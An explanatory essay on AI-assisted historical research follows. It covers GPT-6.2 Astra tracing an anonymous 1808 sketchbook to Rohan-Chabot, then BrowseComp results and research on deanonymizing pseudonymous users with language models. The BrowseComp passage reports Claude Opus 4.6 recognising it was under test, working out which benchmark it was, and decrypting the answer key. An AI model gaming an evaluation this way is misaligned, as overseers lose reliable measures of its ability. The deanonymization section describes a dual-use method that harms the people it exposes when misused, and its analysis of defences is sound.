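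Hundreds of canoes and boats followed the same route every year, so thousands of people could have made the drawings. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 Astra solves a historical sketchbook puzzle* quotes Humphries's explanation that without a name, "it is almost impossible to know where to start looking".

Humphries gave the model images of the album and a short request to identify the artist. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 published a translation of the prompt in *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric*. In the prompt, Humphries mentioned where the album was and how he had found it. He also wondered whether it was connected with Kendall or Berczy (presumably William Berczy, a painter who worked in Montreal in those years), and added that he had not pursued either idea. Both suggestions were wrong, which made the task a harder and more useful test, because language models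 often agree with what a user seems to believe.

### From three dates to a footnote

The fullest account of the search is in unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026), and Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) adds some details. Together they give this sequence:

1. The model used the three dated drawings to rule out Kendall and Berczy.
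2. It searched the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur merchant. On 6 June 1808, two days before the artist drew the Chaudière Falls, Frobisher noted that a man named Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay.
3. A collection of letters, published about a century ago, led the model on to Fort St. Joseph, a British post on Lake Huron. The sketchbook contains a picture of this fort.
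4. Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis, about families who fled the French Revolution, mentioned in a footnote that Chabot had kept a diary of his journey.
5. The model found that Cleveland State University in Ohio had the diary on microfilm, and recommended that Humphries order a copy.

The model's candidate was Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot (1780–1875), a French viscount who had become an officer in the British army. Humphries had never heard of him and, according to Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), at first suspected that the model had made the answer up.

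Most of these steps consist of finding a statement somebody had already written down. The table separates them from the conclusions that no known document stated in a form the model could read.

| Link | Basis | Retrieved or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The artist was at the Chaudière Falls on 8 June | Date on a drawing | Read from the images that Humphries supplied |
| Neither Kendall nor Berczy was the artist | The dated drawings, compared with other records | Inferred |
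| Chabot left for the interior on 6 June | Frobisher's diary | Retrieved |
| Chabot's trail led to Fort St. Joseph | Published letters | Retrieved |
| Chabot made the drawings | The match between his movements and the artist's | Inferred |
| Chabot kept a diary, and a copy is in Cleveland | Thesis footnote and archive listing | Retrieved |
| The diary would show whether he was the artist | What a travel diary is likely to contain | Inferred |

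The central inference was still weak at this stage. McGillivray and McKay left with Chabot, so the departure date fits them just as well, and it also fits whoever paddled the canoes. The impression that a visiting aristocrat is likelier than a fur trader to fill a book with views doesn't prove who filled this one.

The case closely resembles Swanson's work on fish oil. Historians of the French exiles could have known about Chabot's diary but had no reason to look at an unsigned album of Canadian scenes. Historians of the fur trade knew the route but, as Humphries pointed out, don't normally read theses about exiled French families.

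### What the diary showed

Humphries ordered scans of the microfilm and compared them with the album. The album's captions are short, but the handwriting is distinctive. Its capital letters extend forward under the line, and the long tails of its d's curl back over the whole word. The diary was in the same handwriting, and its dates and places matched those in the album.

The best evidence was Chabot's entry for 18 June 1808. He recorded his arrival at Fort St. Joseph, wrote "I made a sketch", and described the view of the fort that appears on one of the album's pages. This is stronger evidence than the handwriting, since such comparisons are subjective, or the route, which many travellers shared. It would be a remarkable coincidence if Chabot sketched that view and another traveller with similar handwriting drew it in the Yale album.

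The model named Chabot and pointed to the diary before Humphries had seen a page of it, so the diary could have proved the model wrong. If Chabot had spent that June in Quebec City, or if his handwriting had been different, the identification would have failed. Few of the medical hypotheses in the previous section had such a clear test so soon.

Humphries considers the diary an important find in itself. It has about 162 pages on life in Canada and the fur trade. *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) reports that the diary came with extracts from the lost archives of the North West Company, one of the two great fur-trading firms. Before this, according to Qubit, Humphries could find only one reference to Chabot's visit in the fur-trade sources, by a trader named George Nelson, who mentioned hearing that a Count Chabot had come to Fort William.

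### How far one success goes

Humphries wrote about the sketchbook because the search succeeded. He had also asked the model other open questions about the fur trade, and it answered some of them only with cautious guesses. In reports of the same interview, 24tv.ua's *Найновіша модель OpenAI за 20 хвилин знайшла автора таємничого альбому 1808 року* says this happened in places, while Punto Informatico's *GPT 6.2 Astra risolve un mistero storico in 20 minuti* says it happened often. Without a count of the questions and the failures, the case shows that such a search can succeed but not how often it does. Cautious answers are better than confident wrong ones, since a historian who follows up a false name may wait weeks for an archive to send copies.

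Knowledge of how the search went comes partly from the model's own account. When Humphries asked the model how it had reached Chabot, it cited the footnote in Reboul's thesis, and Qubit calls the way the model found the travel accounts a mystery. A language model can write a plausible account of its own work that leaves out steps or puts them in the wrong order. Anyone can check that the footnote exists, but not whether the model found it before or after Frobisher's diary. If the model started from the footnote, it already had a candidate with a travel diary and only needed to check whether the dates fitted. That would be a much easier inference than picking Chabot out of thousands of travellers.

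Humphries repeated the task with a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also named Chabot, after about 35 minutes, but did not find his diary. This makes a lucky guess by Astra less likely and suggests that a model can reach the name without the footnote. Fable probably did not copy the answer from reports of Astra's success, because those reports describe the diary. However, the two models could search the same web and probably shared much of their training text, so their answers were not independent.

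Both systems worked out a plausible name, but Fable did not find the diary, the document that mattered most to a historian because it lets other people check the attribution. If Humphries had used Fable alone, he would have had a suggested name without the diary to support it.

Yale had not formally confirmed the attribution when these reports appeared in late November 2026, though a librarian there welcomed the discovery, according to unwire.hk. The catalogue still listed the artist as unknown, and nobody had published an independent check. This is normal a few days after a blog post. A second expert could check the attribution fairly quickly because Yale has put the whole album online.

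Humphries made varying claims about the discovery. In his post, he called it significant and thought it unlikely that a person could replicate what the model did. In an interview that unwire.hk summarizes, he said people could do the same research, but checking the hundreds of names in the documents the model consulted would take years by hand. He told another interviewer that the find was unlikely to make anyone's career. The claim about time is the most convincing. Each step was within a historian's abilities, but no historian had been willing to spend years on a book of sketches without knowing whether the answer existed.

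### Breen's conditions for historical problems

Two months earlier, in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) had listed five conditions for the problems he expected models to solve. The sketchbook meets some of them better than others.

| Breen's condition | The 1808 sketchbook |
|---|---|
| Experts have already identified the problem | Humphries had, though few others knew of it |
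| The necessary data are digitized and accessible | True of the sources that produced the name, but Humphries had to order the diary |
| The problem suits what models do unusually well, such as working in several languages, advanced mathematics, or searching across specialties | Yes, since it joined Canadian trade records to a thesis about French exiles |
| Writing custom computer code would help | Not obviously |
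| Someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed answer | Yes, thanks to the diary |

Breen considered the last condition the most important and thought it helped explain why models had advanced so much faster in mathematics than in the humanities. That condition excludes most of what historians argue about. A diary can show who drew Fort St. Joseph, but no single document could show why the North West Company declined. Humphries doesn't think models are ready for that kind of interpretation.

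Breen named three kinds of problem that fit: breaking codes, tracing a text through translations and adaptations, and connecting findings that only small groups of specialists know. His example of the second came from his own work, where GPT-6 Astra identified, apparently for the first time, a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin from a French alchemical book.

His example of the third kind began when GPT-6 Astra decrypted a German army message from 10 July 1941 that had resisted earlier attempts. Frode Weierud, who studies historical codes and published the message, found signs that the model had found a remark on his website that researchers had located related messages, some of them unencrypted, in the German federal archives. Finding out how much information was available seems to have mattered more than any advance in codebreaking. Weierud could not tell how the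 model had obtained the archive's files, which were not on his site. The decryption can still be checked without knowing this, because a wrong key would almost certainly produce nonsense instead of readable German.

Breen also tried a problem that meets the last condition less well. Edward Kelley, assistant to the Elizabethan scholar John Dee, dictated a book to him in a supposed language of angels. GPT-6 Astra concluded that the book is almost entirely meaningless syllables, and that Kelley repeated himself more after a certain date. Breen found this convincing because Kelley was fairly clearly a fraud. But failing to find a message doesn't prove there isn't one, and no diary entry is likely to settle the matter.

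### BrowseComp: a success rate for difficult searches

OpenAI's BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues published in April 2025, gives some idea of how often such searches succeed. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects including history, science, politics and entertainment. Each has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check.

The question writers started with an answer, such as a particular research paper, and collected facts that each apply to many papers but together fit only that one. One sample question asks for a paper from a certain conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. A reader can confirm the right paper in minutes, but finding it may require looking up the education of thousands of researchers. Similarly, Humphries could test Chabot's name with one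 order to an archive but would have needed years to reach it by elimination.

According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the writers also confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without web access, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could answer the questions. Deep Research is an agent that runs many searches and reads the results before it answers. When other question writers tried BrowseComp, they gave up on about 71% of the questions after two hours. They answered 86% of the rest correctly, or about a quarter of all the questions.

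| System | Date of result | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | April 2025 | 1.9% |
| Human question writers, up to two hours each | April 2025 | about 25% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | April 2025 | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 89.3% |

Each system's developers reported its score, and later models have probably done better still. Every BrowseComp question has an answer that someone has already found on the open web, so a high score doesn't mean that a model would solve nine historical mysteries out of ten. Humphries had no guarantee that the artist could be identified there. The artist might have been one of the many travellers who left no trace, or the only evidence might have been in an archive that nobody has digitized.

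A failed search can lead to a wrong answer here as easily as in the tests with long documents. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists several successors to BrowseComp, including a Chinese version and one called BrowseComp-Plus, which separates searching from reasoning. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so every system searches the same material. In its first results, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with an ordinary keyword search and 70.1% with a better search program, so the extra 14 points came from finding the right pages.

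A fixed collection also avoids leaked answers. OpenAI published the BrowseComp answers only in encrypted form, but researchers have since printed some of the questions and answers in papers about the test. An agent searching the web can find one of these papers and copy the answer. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that this had happened on nine questions when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. On two others, the model failed to find the answer through ordinary searches, guessed that the question came from a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key.

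When Anthropic blocked these routes and reran the affected questions, the overall score for several agents working together fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point, from roughly 87%. But the way an agent found an answer matters as well as the answer, because a marker who saw only the final answers would have counted both decoded ones as successful research.

### Linking anonymous accounts to names

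A system that can identify a man who died in 1875 can use similar methods on the living. Many people write online under invented names, which they keep for years, and mention their job, their town or an illness in passing. Each detail fits many people, but a combination may fit only one. If a fraction pᵢ of the population shares detail i, and the details are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit all of them is

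N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where N is the size of the population. In a country of 60 million, suppose that one person in twenty shares each detail. Five details leave about 19 people, and six leave about one. Real details are often related, so it takes more of them. Someone who mentions a fishing boat is also likelier to live by the sea, and the second fact then adds little.

Researchers have known for decades that a few scattered facts can identify an unnamed person. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and full date of birth were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Such work generally needed databases with matching columns, which ordinary conversation doesn't have, or a person to decide which facts to compare.

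Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could work directly from what people write. To mark the results, the researchers needed accounts whose true matches they already knew. They used three sets:

- users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, matched to profiles on the professional network LinkedIn, for people who had publicly connected the two
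- accounts in different film discussion groups on Reddit that belonged to the same person
- single Reddit accounts whose history the researchers divided into an earlier and a later part, as if two people had written them

In the most favourable setting, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right (precision). The best method without language models found almost none at the same precision. In a separate test, an agent with web access identified some of the people in interviews that Anthropic had published without names.

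Getting a tenth of the proposed matches wrong is serious when each match amounts to accusing somebody of writing something. The share of wrong matches could also be much higher in practice. The second column below shows a case where only one account in ten has a match among the people the system searches, and the system makes wrong matches at the same rate as before.

| Outcome for 1,000 accounts | Every account has a match | One in ten has a match |
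|---|---|---|
| Linked to the right person | 680 | 68 |
| Linked to the wrong person | 76 | 76 |
| Left unlinked | 244 | 856 |
| Share of proposed links that are right | 90% | 47% |

The second column is invented, and a system could make fewer errors by proposing fewer links, but the example shows why the 90% depends on whom the system is searching for. Humphries could check the identification of Chabot against a diary in his own handwriting, but someone a program has wrongly linked to an account may have no such document to clear them, and may never learn of the accusation.

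Lermen and colleagues concluded, "Pseudonymity does not provide meaningful protection online." Their results support this best for people who write a lot under one name and take few precautions. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were evidently not hiding. Someone afraid of an employer or a government would probably reveal less and be harder to find. But the study dates from February 2026, and models have since become considerably better at long searches.

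### Secrecy that depended on effort

Many facts were private only because nobody would make the effort to collect them. The American legal term for this is "practical obscurity". In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI need not release a man's criminal record to journalists, although the individual entries could be public in courthouses and police stations around the country. The court reasoned that a compiled summary differs greatly from scattered records, because the effort of searching for them protects the person.

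This protection depends on cost. Suppose that identifying one anonymous writer takes an investigator ten hours at $50 an hour. Someone might pay $500 to expose one prominent critic, but exposing 10,000 ordinary ones would cost $5 million. If a program can identify each writer for $2, exposing all 10,000 costs $20,000, and whoever pays no longer has to choose a target, even though no new facts have become public. The same problem arises when developers remove dangerous facts from training data, since the pieces can remain in harmless documents.

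Cheaper searches can also change the legal status of information. European data protection law treats a text as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person in it, given the cost, time and technology available. A set of interviews could meet that standard when a university publishes it but no longer meet it a few years later, even if the text hasn't changed. The university could then take the file down, but copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

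### Proposed defences

People can protect themselves by mentioning fewer details, using a different username for each subject and deleting old posts. Lermen and colleagues advise anyone who keeps one username to assume that others can link it to a real identity, and that each added detail makes this more likely. But they also note that those details give online communities their value. Someone asking for advice about a rare illness has to describe it, and other patients benefit from the description.

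Websites can limit how quickly anyone downloads posts, look for automated copying and stop offering whole posting histories in bulk. These measures make it harder to search for thousands of people at once. They do little to protect a single target, whose posts an investigator can read at normal speed, and they hinder researchers with legitimate reasons to study the same discussions. Organizations that publish interviews or medical stories have more control. Before release, they can test the text by trying to identify the people in it, or they can show the full text only to researchers who sign an agreement.

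Companies that run language models could try to detect and refuse requests to identify anonymous people. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because the work divides into summarizing, searching and ranking, and each task looks harmless by itself. Anyone can also run an openly available model on their own computers, where no company sees the requests. Strict refusals would also block some legitimate research. Humphries asked a model to identify the artist of some unsigned drawings, and someone trying to expose a living cartoonist could make nearly the same request.
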